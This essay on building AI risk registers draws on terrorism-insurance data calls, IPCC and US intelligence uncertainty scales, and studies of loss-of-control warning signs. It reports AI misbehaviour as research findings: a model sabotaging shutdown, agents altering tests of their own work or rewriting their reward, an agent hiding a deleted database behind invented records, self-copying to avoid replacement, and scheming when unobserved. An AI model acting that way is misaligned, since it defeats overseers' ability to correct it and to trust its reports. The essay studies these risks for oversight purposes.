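Insurers usually predict losses from past claims, but there have been too few large terrorist attacks for that. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes an alternative, an annual survey (or "data call") in which officials outline an attack that has never happened and insurers calculate what it would cost them under their existing policies.

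The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists seize a cargo jet and blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The explosion hits eleven of them. Malware simultaneously disables a large cloud provider, whose services return in four equal stages over a week. The Treasury specifies the start time (11 a.m. on a Tuesday), the coordinates, the damage at each distance and the share of workers killed.

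The insurers' answers add up to about $14.6 billion. Cyber losses, mostly from businesses that could not use the cloud, account for about $12.9 billion of this, and the explosion itself for only about $1.6 billion. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, came to about $1.5 billion. Someone who pictured the Ashburn attack mainly as a plane crash would have missed most of its cost.

### The proposal for AI

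*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) argues that the US government should run a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risks. It points to an April 2026 meeting where the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve discussed the dangers of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model with leading banks, and takes this as a tacit admission that nobody was prepared.

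Their main argument is that insurers have skills that existing AI war games lack. The research organisation RAND has run games about loss of control, but such games do not produce systematic estimates of the total damage. A government can also require insurers to take part. More than 700 insurers may have answered the terrorism survey in 2017, compared with the 57 firms in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

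Carpenter and his co-authors also respond to the objection that AI catastrophes are too unpredictable to insure. They argue that a cyberattack or an engineered disease does similar kinds of damage whether or not AI was involved, so insurers can draw on what they already know. They add that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001, but a thriving industry now covers it.

The first reply is persuasive for AI disasters that resemble familiar ones. Underwriters could estimate the cost of three airlines losing their booking systems for several days, whoever disabled them. They would have much less evidence for an estimate if nobody could ever regain control of the agent.

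The second reply needs qualifying, because the market's success does not show that insurers have learned to price terrorism on their own. The Congressional Research Service agrees that terrorism cover became widely available and largely affordable, but it finds little sign of a lasting private solution. It also considers it uncertain whether the cover would survive without the government's support, for which insurers pay no premium.

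### Does a new scenario reduce ignorance?

In the model, every new scenario removes an event from the unimagined set. A scenario reduces ignorance if it contains a mechanism that nobody had considered, but some scenarios only lengthen the list. A CFC maker could have added ten accounts of factory fires to its list without learning anything about the ozone layer. Replacing the airlines in the Monday scenario with hospitals may change the amount of harm, but it adds nothing about how the agent escapes. The payment account is a more useful detail if earlier entries had overlooked it.

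Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to imagine events like those they already know. The Ashburn scenario, for example, begins with terrorists seizing a plane, as the attacks of 2001 did. Carpenter and colleagues recommend varied teams and outside checks on how the scenarios are written, and argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios.

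Nobody knows how many harms remain unimagined, and the number may grow as AI systems gain new abilities. This makes it hard for an agency to decide when to stop looking. *Dark Speculation* says the agency should write and underwrite another scenario if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. But the benefit depends on what the scenario would uncover, which the agency does not know until somebody has written it.

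Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many harms remain unlisted. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one team lists 20 harms, another lists 25, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's harms, so if it also found half of all harms, the total is 50. The teams have listed 35 between them, which leaves about 15. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to think of the same obvious harms and miss the same obscure ones. But if the lists hardly overlap, the search is clearly far from finished.

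Publishing scenarios is also risky. Criminals could copy them, and Carpenter and colleagues note that a misaligned AI might learn what its overseers are prepared for and do something else. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make it harder for companies to learn from one another.

### Can underwriters price it?

Insurers already price some related risks. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) reports that the price of one kind of cyber reinsurance (insurance for insurers) fell 32% in January 2026 after low losses and strong competition. In March a reinsurer issued a catastrophe bond for cloud outages, whose buyers lose money if a defined outage occurs.

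Insurance for AI itself is harder to buy. EconoFact cites a Financial Times report that in 2025 OpenAI could not get as much insurance as it might need for lawsuits. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the problem partly to missing data on how often AI losses occur and how large they are. It also notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

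The terrorism exercise is a precedent for only one of the two estimates that dark speculation requires. The U.S. Treasury asks insurers how much the Ashburn attack would cost them, but not how likely it is. The essay claims that underwriting would play down the least plausible catastrophes, but the Treasury's form has no place for underwriters to give a low probability to a scenario they think is absurd.

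The U.S. Treasury estimates how often cyberattacks occur with a modelling tool that simulates many possible years. For a ransomware attack through an email provider, the Treasury calculated an average loss of $20.5 million a year across about 298,000 policies from 23 small insurers. Such a tool can draw on a long history of cyberattacks, but no similar history exists for loss of control over AI.

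The Treasury also settles difficult questions by assumption. In the Ashburn scenario, a terrorist group claims responsibility, officials quickly certify the attack, and insurers do not have to model legal liability or fines. The American Academy of Actuaries points out that after a real cyberattack, nobody may know for some time who was responsible or why. An AI scenario would have to settle similar questions in advance, such as whether an agent's actions count as an attack, an accident or a faulty product, because insurers may cover these differently.

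Nobody has been able to compare the insurers' answers with a certified loss, because the government has never certified an attack under the Act. Underwriters risk money in their daily work, but not on these answers, which reach the Treasury only in combined, anonymous form. With catastrophe bonds, investors would risk money on the estimates. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes such bonds for AI, with safer developers paying less, but investors would still need a defined event to bet on.

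An AI version of the data call could therefore improve many severity estimates in a register, especially where the damage would be familiar. It would improve likelihood estimates much less. An underwriter who gives the Monday scenario a 1% chance each year has no more relevant data than the experts whose estimates of AI catastrophe differed so widely.

### Vivid detail

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Forecasters who were asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations gave a higher probability than those who were asked only about a break. But a break that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a break in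 general, because it is one of the ways a break could happen.

Carpenter and colleagues rely on separating the writers from the underwriters, so that sceptical underwriters can give a frightening story a low frequency. They also consider underwriters who share the writers' alarm, and show that the exercise could then lead a regulator to impose an unjustified ban. They have no evidence about whether sceptical or alarmed underwriters are more common. Separation helps if writers are attached to their own stories, but the underwriters still read all the vivid details.

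An agency could test whether detail inflates probability estimates by giving half of the underwriters the full Monday scenario and the other half a single sentence, such as "an agent that staff have ordered to shut down disrupts other companies for several days". The sentence covers the full scenario and many others, so underwriters should give it the higher probability. If they give the full scenario the higher probability, the detail has inflated their estimate.

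Detailed scenarios can also distort the total when the agency adds up the estimates. The chance that an agent will disable exactly three airlines between a Monday and a Thursday is close to zero, so estimates from underwriters who take the scenario literally will add almost nothing to the total. If they instead estimate the chance of any similar event, ten versions of the story at 2% a year each will add up to 20%, although all ten describe the same 2% risk. Carpenter and colleagues note that categories must not overlap if their estimates are to be added. The agency could meet this condition by asking once for the frequency of each general kind of event, and using the detailed stories only to estimate losses and find safeguards.

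### A standing entry for unidentified harms

However many scenarios a company writes, it will still miss some harms. It can keep a permanent entry in its risk register for harms that nobody has identified. Carpenter and colleagues do not propose such an entry, and their estimate excludes events that nobody has imagined.

However, they also warn that people who speculate may become overconfident and underestimate what they have not imagined, and this concern supports having a permanent entry for unlisted harms. A register with 200 carefully written entries looks complete, and the permanent entry would remind anyone who adds up the figures that it isn't. It would also make someone responsible for continuing the search and provide a place to record precautions that help against many surprises, such as a financial reserve or the ability to withdraw a system.

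With a permanent entry for unlisted harms, staff would also have somewhere to report an observation that fits no other entry. Suppose an engineer notices that agents which should be working separately are leaving each other messages. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and no other entry covers messages between agents. Without the permanent entry, the engineer may not tell anyone.

Nobody can assess a register entry for unlisted harms in the usual way. Its score could be anything from 1 to 25, no evidence could justify closing it, and its owner may copy the same sentence into every quarterly report. A manager could also put an awkward but well-known harm under this entry to avoid giving that harm an owner and a deadline. Because the entry applies to every system, it gives no reason to treat one system more cautiously than another.

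The last objection is the weakest, because unlisted harms matter more for some systems than for others. A new agent with access to a company's servers could cause unforeseen harm in more ways than a content filter that can only block text. The entry could record this difference without a score.

The other objections apply mainly to an entry that contains only a warning. They are much weaker if the owner has to report who searched for new harms, what they found and which observations remain unexplained, and has to give any harm its own entry as soon as somebody can describe it. The owner could also count how many incidents had no entry beforehand. If 3 of last year's 12 incidents had none, the register missed a quarter of them. With so few incidents, the fraction is only a rough guide, and it mostly reflects small, frequent surprises because catastrophes are too rare to measure this way.

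## Which fields an entry needs in each state

The owner of the content-filter entry reports a miss rate, but the owner of a permanent entry for unlisted harms would report searches and unexplained observations. A form with one box for likelihood and one for severity suits only the filter entry. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts, who faced a similar problem before AI developers did, now record what they think separately from how much evidence they have for it, because their readers need to know both.

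### Evidence, agreement and confidence at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, asks its authors to judge the evidence for a finding before they put a number on it. Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), they rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. Where these ratings allow it, they combine them into a level of confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Confidence describes how well founded a finding is and is not meant to be read as a probability.

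How much the authors may claim depends on what they know:

| What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or its causes are poorly known or hard to measure | Evidence and agreement, with no confidence level |
| Its direction but not its size | Confidence if possible |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, with the assumptions |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
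| The probability of an event | The probability, if confidence in it is at least high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, including its extremes |

By these rules, the filter's miss rate belongs near the bottom of the table. For loss of control, assessors can give a range at best. The severity of a misaligned goal belongs in the top row, because it could be anything from a wasted afternoon to sabotaged servers. An IPCC report would give it no confidence level and would explain what the severity depends on.

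Risk matrices encourage assessors to pick a middle score when nobody knows the likelihood, such as giving loss of control a 3 out of 5. The IPCC guidance also forbids this on its own likelihood scale, where the middle term, "about as likely as not", means a probability of 33% to 66% and may not be used to express a lack of knowledge.

Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest assessing findings separately when one depends on another. An engineer may be very confident that operators could not recall an agent that had copied itself to a machine outside their control, but have little idea whether the agent would ever copy itself that way. A single rating of "low confidence" for the whole scenario would hide the engineer's confidence in the first finding.

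They also suggest that group members write down their own estimates before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. A register could keep the individual estimates, because a single agreed number hides how much they differ, as the average did in the survey of 272 experts.

### Probability and confidence in US intelligence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, separates the two judgements even more strictly. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to state how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. They may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since a reader could easily take "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that an attack is likely.

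ODNI and the IPCC both use seven likelihood terms, but similar words have different meanings:

| IPCC term | Probability | ODNI term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
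| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The IPCC calls a 15% chance "unlikely" and ODNI calls it "very unlikely", so a register that uses such words should print the numbers beside them. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that readers may interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how serious the outcome seems, which would be a particular problem for entries about catastrophes.

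The ODNI and IPCC probability scales are too coarse for rare disasters. A company deciding whether to spend €2 million to prevent a €1 billion loss needs to know whether the probability is above 0.2%. ODNI's lowest band starts at 1%, and the IPCC's lowest term covers everything from 0 to 1%. The order-of-magnitude bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend would at least separate 0.01% from 0.1% and 1%.

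The directive is more useful for the explanation it requires alongside the number. Analysts must explain why they are uncertain, for example because their information is old or has gaps. They must state any assumption their argument depends on and what follows if it is wrong. They must also say whether the judgement differs from the previous one and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change it. ODNI amended the directive in 2022 and approved a further revision of the standards in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

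Probability and confidence depend on each other, even when an entry records them separately. The National Intelligence University (2024), a US government college for intelligence officers, gives an example with two imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and report moderate confidence, but should not write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and report low confidence, because weak grounds don't justify near-certainty. Likewise, if a register entry puts loss of control at one in a million but rates the evidence as weak, a reader should ask why the assessor is almost certain it won't happen.

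### Strength of knowledge and unmeasured risks

The risk researcher Terje Aven has long argued that a probability should come with a rating of the knowledge behind it. In a scheme he developed with Roger Flage, knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree, and they understand the phenomenon well enough to predict it. It is weak if the analysis relies on major simplifications, the data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or they understand the phenomenon poorly. Cases in between are medium.

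By this test, the knowledge behind the filter's miss rate is strong for known requests, while that behind any probability assigned to loss of control is weak on all four counts. The four answers are more useful to a risk owner than the overall rating. More tests will help if data are missing, but not if experts disagree because they define the event differently.

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, covers risks that have no probability. It asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and to consider other ways of tracking risks for which no metric exists yet. It also says that failing to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low. In a spreadsheet, however, a formula that adds up the scores will usually treat an empty likelihood box as zero, which can make an unmeasured risk look low.

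In its framework, NIST also asks for a record of scope. Ziosi and colleagues say organisations should specify why they are developing a system, its features and requirements, who has a stake in it and where people will use it. They argue that organisations also need to consider unintended uses. This is harder for frontier AI because what a model can do depends on its prompts and the tools connected to it. In a register, a coding agent that gains access to a company's payment account is a new system, even if nobody has retrained the model.

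### How Uuk and colleagues rate plausibility

Uuk and colleagues apply a rating of evidence directly to loss of control. They start from a definition, co-written by Aven, that treats plausibility as a mixture of likelihood and judgements about the supporting knowledge. They drop the likelihood because, they say, few studies in this field discuss probabilities, and rate only how good the evidence is and which way it points.

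They first reviewed published accounts of how people might lose control of AI and extracted eight properties that could contribute to it. They then chose 19 studies that test for these properties. Some studies cover several properties, so there are 25 pairs of study and property to assess. Three of the authors independently rated each pair on three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity is whether the study measures the property it claims to measure. A model that recognises a public test question may simply remember the question, which is different from knowing that somebody is testing it.
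- Content validity is whether the study covers all the important aspects of the property. Copying files to another machine, for example, is only part of replicating without help.
- External validity is whether the findings would hold outside the experiment.

Each rating is "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating becomes the result. A fixed rule turns the three results into a label. If any result is "insufficient", the study is "speculative". Otherwise, two or more "reasonable" results make it "highly plausible", and fewer make it "weakly plausible". If the evidence counts against the property, the labels are "highly implausible" and "weakly implausible" instead.

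The labels for individual studies determine the label for the property. A property is highly plausible if at least one study is labeled highly plausible and no study gives weak or strong evidence of implausibility. It is weakly plausible if the best available evidence is weak and most of it supports plausibility. It is speculative if every study is labeled speculative, or if the evidence conflicts and is about evenly balanced. The same rules apply to implausibility.

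| Property | Studies for | Studies against | Label | Label with strict or generous rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
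| Reward hacking | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Six of the eight properties are weakly plausible and none is highly plausible, so Uuk and colleagues describe loss of control as "weakly plausible" overall. They do not calculate this from the eight labels, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties combine.

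The same label can describe very different bodies of evidence. Strategic deception has seven studies, and its label does not drop under strict rating. Goal misgeneralisation has one study, and the raters doubted whether the behaviour in it was goal misgeneralisation. The rule also assigns "speculative" to both a property with no usable evidence and autonomous replication, on which two fairly sound studies disagree.

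For situational awareness, the written rule does not clearly produce the published label, "weakly implausible". One study is highly implausible, two are weakly implausible and two are weakly plausible. The two weakly plausible studies rule out "highly implausible", but because the weak studies are evenly split, someone applying the rule literally could choose "speculative". The published label is a defensible judgement, since the best study counts against the property.

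The raters all agreed on 45 of the 75 ratings, and at least two of them agreed on 29 of the rest. But almost four fifths of their individual ratings were "proceed with caution", so they would often have agreed by chance. Any two raters agreed about 73% of the time, compared with about 64% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.24. Uuk and colleagues also report a measure designed for lopsided ratings, which was 0.67. The raters had seen lists of possible flaws generated by AI models, which may have made their ratings more alike.

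### Why "weakly plausible" is not a low probability

Translating "weakly plausible" into a likelihood of 2 out of 5 would be a mistake, because "weakly" describes the evidence and doesn't support either a low or a high likelihood. If every test of deception used an artificial office with a fictional threat to the model, deception would be rated weakly plausible whether real models deceived their users once a year or every day.

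Better evidence may also be hard to obtain for the most dangerous properties. No study in the review had reasonable external validity, and for some properties perhaps none responsibly could, because a fully realistic test of whether an agent can escape would risk letting it escape. Uuk and colleagues therefore suggest that weak evidence may partly reflect a limit on what researchers can safely test. Under their rule, however, a study needs only two "reasonable" ratings out of three to be highly plausible, so reasonable construct and content validity would be enough. One study reached that standard, and its evidence was against situational awareness.

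The choice of studies probably did not cause the low ratings, because Uuk and colleagues prioritized influential work, which tends to report striking results.

The age of the evidence is a more serious limitation. Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025 and assessed systems available up to the middle of that year. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came later. A developer who copied "weakly plausible" into an entry for a current agent would be recording a judgement about older ones. The entry should therefore give the date of the evidence, the number of studies on each side and their main weakness. Uuk and colleagues intend the labels as a baseline and publish the full scoring rules so that others can update the labels.

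### The fields for each state

No published AI register appears to sort its entries by Stirling's four states. Existing texts propose many of the necessary fields, though usually for other purposes. Fields marked "inferred" in the table below follow from Stirling's account of the state, but none of these texts proposes them in this form.

| State | Field | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| All four | System version, permissions, intended use and date of assessment | NIST and Ziosi and colleagues for scope; version and date inferred |
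| Risk | Probability or rate over a stated period | Campos and colleagues |
| Risk | Data source and sample size | ODNI for the source; sample size inferred |
| Uncertainty | Range of likelihoods | Mastrandrea and colleagues; Wisakanto and colleagues |
| Uncertainty | Evidence and agreement behind the range | Mastrandrea and colleagues |
| Uncertainty | Main assumptions, and what changes if they are wrong | ODNI |
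| Uncertainty | Indicators that would change the range | ODNI |
| Ambiguity | Rival definitions of the harm, with an assessment under each | Inferred |
| Ambiguity | Who holds each definition | Inferred; ODNI requires something similar when agencies disagree |
| Ambiguity | Who is affected | NIST, which asks who has a stake in the system |
| Ignorance | Search methods and who searched | Campos and colleagues |
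| Ignorance | Date of the last search and the version searched | Inferred |

An entry would have these fields in addition to its existing owner, severity and safeguards. Most entries contain judgements in several states, so an owner would use the fields that fit each judgement instead of choosing one state for the whole entry.

The ambiguity fields have the weakest precedents. The IPCC's agreement rating covers disagreement among experts about a finding, but doesn't distinguish disputes about facts from disputes about what counts as harm. Wisakanto and colleagues sort AI risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them, and recommend methods for each combination. Their scheme doesn't cover people who understand an outcome equally well but disagree about whether it is bad. Without separate fields for ambiguity, a register will probably record such a dispute as a wide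 range of likelihoods, and somebody may spend months trying to narrow that range.

The closest precedent for an ignorance entry is open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a system without a fixed list of harms to look for. Campos and colleagues recommend that both a developer's staff and outsiders do this. They also recommend recording the methods and experts involved when developers build scenarios from known and newly discovered risks. The date of the last search matters because systems change. If testers searched in January and the agent gained access to outside servers in March, the January search covered a less dangerous system.

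Old judgements should stay in the entry with their dates. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts can become too attached to earlier estimates, and ODNI wants analysts to avoid standard phrases when they explain what new information or reasoning led to each change. If the range for loss of control falls from 1–10% to 0.1–1%, a reader can then check whether somebody tested a new safeguard or only changed the definition.

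### The three entries completed

With invented details, the three example entries might look like this:

| Field | Content filter | Loss of control | Misaligned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and date | Filter version 4, requests in English, 1 September | Coding agent version 3 with access to rented servers, 1 September | The same coding agent, 1 September |
| Measured rate and source | 20 misses in 10,000 tests (0.2%) | No ignored orders in 300 shutdown drills | Agent altered the tests of its own work in 6 of 400 tasks (1.5%) |
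| Range | 0.12% to 0.31% for known requests | 0.001% to 3.1% over the next year | 0.1% to 10% of customers' tasks |
| Evidence and agreement | Robust, high | Limited, low | Limited, medium |
| Main assumption | Real requests resemble the tests | Monitoring works equally well on an agent that resists | Cheating in tests predicts cheating at work |
| Indicator | User reports imply a miss rate above 0.4% | Agent opens an account that nobody authorised | Agent edits a customer's tests without permission |
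| Rival definitions and holders | Policy team: only usable instructions count as a miss. Fraud team: so does a general explanation | Safety team: a shutdown order fails for a day. Customers: the agent acts outside its permissions | Training team: the reward was faulty. Product team: the agent has the wrong goal |
| People affected | Fraud victims | Owners of outside servers | Customers who rely on the code |
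| Last search | Outside testers, 20 August, version 4 | Two teams writing scenarios separately, 3 July, version 3 | Open-ended red-teaming, 20 May, version 2 |

The loss-of-control column shows why an entry needs a range beside its measured rate. With no failures in 300 drills, the developer can be 95% confident that the agent ignores fewer than about 1% of orders. But if staff issue 100 real orders a year, a failure rate of 1% would still give a 63% chance of at least one failure. Although the drills provide good evidence about whether the shutdown command works, they tested an agent with no particular reason to resist. The range stays wide because they provide very little evidence about whether a determined agent could defeat the command.

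For the misaligned goal, the 1.5% was measured, but nobody knows how far the behaviour carries over to customers' work, so the range for that work extends from well below 1.5% to well above it. Published evidence doesn't settle this. Uuk and colleagues describe an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024) in which models that had learned to exploit simple flaws in training went on to rewrite their own reward in fewer than 1% of cases. Further training did not eliminate the behaviour, but Denison and colleagues had deliberately taught the models to exploit flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. The entry's severity also needs a range, from 1 to 5 if the agent has broad access.

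Each owner can see a different next step. The filter's owner mainly needs the policy and fraud teams to agree on what counts as a miss, because more tests would barely change the miss rate. For loss of control, engineers could run the monitoring software against a model they have trained to evade it. The most urgent task for the misaligned goal is a new search, since the last one examined version 2.

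### Whether anyone will read the extra fields

US intelligence agencies have tried something similar, with discouraging results. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with reports that gave a percentage for each judgement and a letter for confidence in the sources, but later dropped the scheme. The 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, which proved badly wrong, contained unexplained confidence levels. Using information up to April 2019, the National Intelligence University found that agencies still disagreed about what the levels meant, and that most reports appeared to default to "moderate". Senior readers were confused when confidence and likelihood appeared in the same sentence, and a 2015 rule separating them did not end the confusion.

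This is good evidence against adding another three-point rating to a register. A risk owner can write "medium" beside "strength of knowledge" with as little thought as an assessor can write 3 beside "likelihood". It is weaker evidence against the other fields, which ask for facts. A risk owner can't enter "300 shutdown drills" by default, and a reader can understand it without knowing what a confidence level is. An organisation that wants a short form should therefore drop the ratings first and keep the sample size, the main assumption and the date of the last search.

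An organisation could also check whether the fields affect decisions. It could give half of a review committee the full loss-of-control entry and the other half only its score, then ask each half which safeguard to buy. If the two halves gave the same answers across a dozen entries, the extra fields would not be worth the time they take.

### Whether a label excuses people from estimating

Wisakanto and colleagues believe assessors should estimate likelihood and severity even for events without precedent. They accept that the results will be rough, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. If a register treats uncertainty as an acceptable entry, owners might stop before making even a rough estimate. ODNI has the same worry about its analysts, and tells them not to avoid difficult judgements in order to reduce the risk of being wrong.

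The uncertainty fields address this concern better than a label alone because they require an estimated range, its main assumption and an indicator.

The concern remains stronger for ambiguity and ignorance. In the field for rival definitions, the owner has to assess the harm under each one, even if they claim that nobody can assess it until everyone agrees on a definition. For example, the coding agent's owner can estimate how often the agent will act outside its permissions even if the safety team does not call that loss of control. Nobody can estimate harms that nobody has imagined, so for those the owner can only show that people have searched.

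### Ranking entries that have no single score

Managers can quickly sort 200 entries by a single score but not by ranges, though ranges still allow some comparisons. Suppose loss of control would cost €1 billion and has a probability of 0.001% to 3.1% a year. Its expected annual loss is then between €10,000 and €31 million. If the register also lists expected annual losses of €50 million to €80 million for data leaks and €1 million to €3 million for filter failures, data leaks rank first wherever the true figures fall within those ranges. The order of the other two is undecided because their ranges overlap.

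If filter failures cost about €2 million a year, loss of control ranks above them when its probability exceeds 0.2%. Managers can ask their experts whether the probability exceeds that threshold, which is easier to answer than what the probability is. If the experts cannot answer, there is no defensible way to order the two entries, and a matrix that ranked them anyway would hide the problem. The comparison covers only expected losses, so a company particularly worried about irreversible harm may have reason to rank loss of control higher.

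When people disagree about definitions, an entry needs a separate ranking under each one. If loss of control is among the ten most serious entries under both the safety team's definition and the customers', managers can prioritize it without settling the disagreement. If it ranks third under one and ninetieth under the other, someone has to decide which definition to use.

Ranking by strength of evidence instead would favour harms with simple causes, though managers might be tempted to do it because every entry has some evidence. Uuk and colleagues point out that loss of control may appear less well supported than risks with simpler causes, even when the danger is comparable, and they advise regulators against holding both to the same standard of evidence. The filter would rank first because it is easy to test, even if its failures did little damage.

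## How entries are reviewed and moved between states

Many organisations review every entry in a risk register on the same schedule, perhaps once a quarter, and ask each owner to score it again. This works for the content filter, because staff can run another 10,000 tests and compare the results. If the filter missed 20 requests last time and misses 25 this time, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it misses 40, the owner should look for a cause, such as new wording that users have discovered, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only once or twice in a hundred comparisons.

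A quarterly review of loss of control has nothing similar to measure. A quarter without an incident is almost as likely if the yearly probability is 3.1%, the top of the entry's range, as if it is 0.001%, the bottom, so it hardly favours either figure. The owner will probably copy the old range or lower it because nothing went wrong, though the evidence doesn't justify lowering it. A scheduled review still stops people forgetting the entry, but something other than the date has to prompt a new assessment.

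A new version of the system or a new permission should prompt reviewers to search for harms that nobody has listed, not only repeat the old tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recalls that OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect in April 2025 that its GPT-4o model had become so eager to please that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. It also cites an analysis of an online forum about ChatGPT, where posts about emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported the problem. The researchers analysing the forum already knew what to look for, so the signal was probably less obvious at the time. But reading users' complaints takes little effort and can reveal harms that no existing test covers.

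### Indicators and indications

An observed sign can prompt the review of an entry classed as uncertainty. After the Second World War, US intelligence agencies developed a method called indications and warning to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies this method to AI. An indicator is something to watch for, such as an agent obtaining access that nobody authorised. An indication is evidence that it is happening, such as a log showing that an agent obtained such access last Tuesday.

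The seven indicators came from four private meetings of AI companies, safety researchers, academics and policy experts between April and October 2025, along with interviews and two simulated crises. They were chosen based on the participants' judgement and on behaviour already seen in models.

| Indicator | What staff might notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Missing reasoning records, invented justifications | Models acted covertly less often when aware of being tested |
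| Manipulation | Different behaviour towards vulnerable users | Models learned to target users open to manipulation, even when these were only 2% of the total |
| Deception | Answers that differ between tests and real use | A coding agent hid a deleted database behind more than 4,000 invented user records |
| Self-preservation | Attempts to avoid shutdown or replacement | OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs |
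| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions | No case given under this heading |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Success in training, failure in new settings | The agent that ignored the coin once researchers had moved it |
| Model and behaviour drift | Unlogged changes, gradual loss of truthfulness | Changes in ChatGPT's behaviour over time |

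Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven have already appeared, but they label none of their cases as unauthorised resource acquisition. The closest case is an experiment in which models that expected developers to replace them sometimes copied themselves to what they took to be an outside server.

An indication still needs interpreting, because it may have an innocent explanation. In a shutdown experiment by the research group Palisade, the models may have sabotaged the shutdown because they thought finishing the task mattered more. The researchers therefore repeated the test with clearer instructions that shutdown took priority. Sabotage became less common but persisted in some models, so confusion explains at most part of it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated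 files. This is a weaker case, because human programmers also write insecure code and the same flaws could appear in a model with no unintended goal.

An indication should move the estimate less if it would often appear anyway. Suppose that half of the agents on course for a loss of control would open an unauthorised account, and 5% of other agents would. One such account multiplies the odds by ten, so a range of 0.001% to 3.1% becomes about 0.01% to 24%. If 40% of other agents opened such accounts, the range would only rise to about 0.001% to 3.8%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues attach no frequencies to their indicators. A developer can estimate the rate among other agents from its own logs, but would have to guess the rate among dangerous ones.

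A warning scale from 0 to 5 combines the indications. At level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns or two indicators in one system. Level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work.

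The levels overlap in practice. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the database deletion as isolated and quickly contained, which fits level 2. But they also find three indicators (deception, self-preservation and scheming), along with concealment, and the deletion did measurable harm. The case therefore meets every level 4 condition except widespread incidents, and it is unclear from the scale whether all the conditions have to hold. A company that adopts the scale should settle this first, and should also write down its response to each level in advance, because the original method was meant to let officials prepare their responses before a threat arrived.

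### Whether the signs appear too late

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge three limits. Loss of control may happen in a way nobody has foreseen and that no indicator covers. By level 4, the dangerous systems may already be in use at scale. AI systems act faster than people can respond, which may leave too little time for containment. They take no position on which level applies now.

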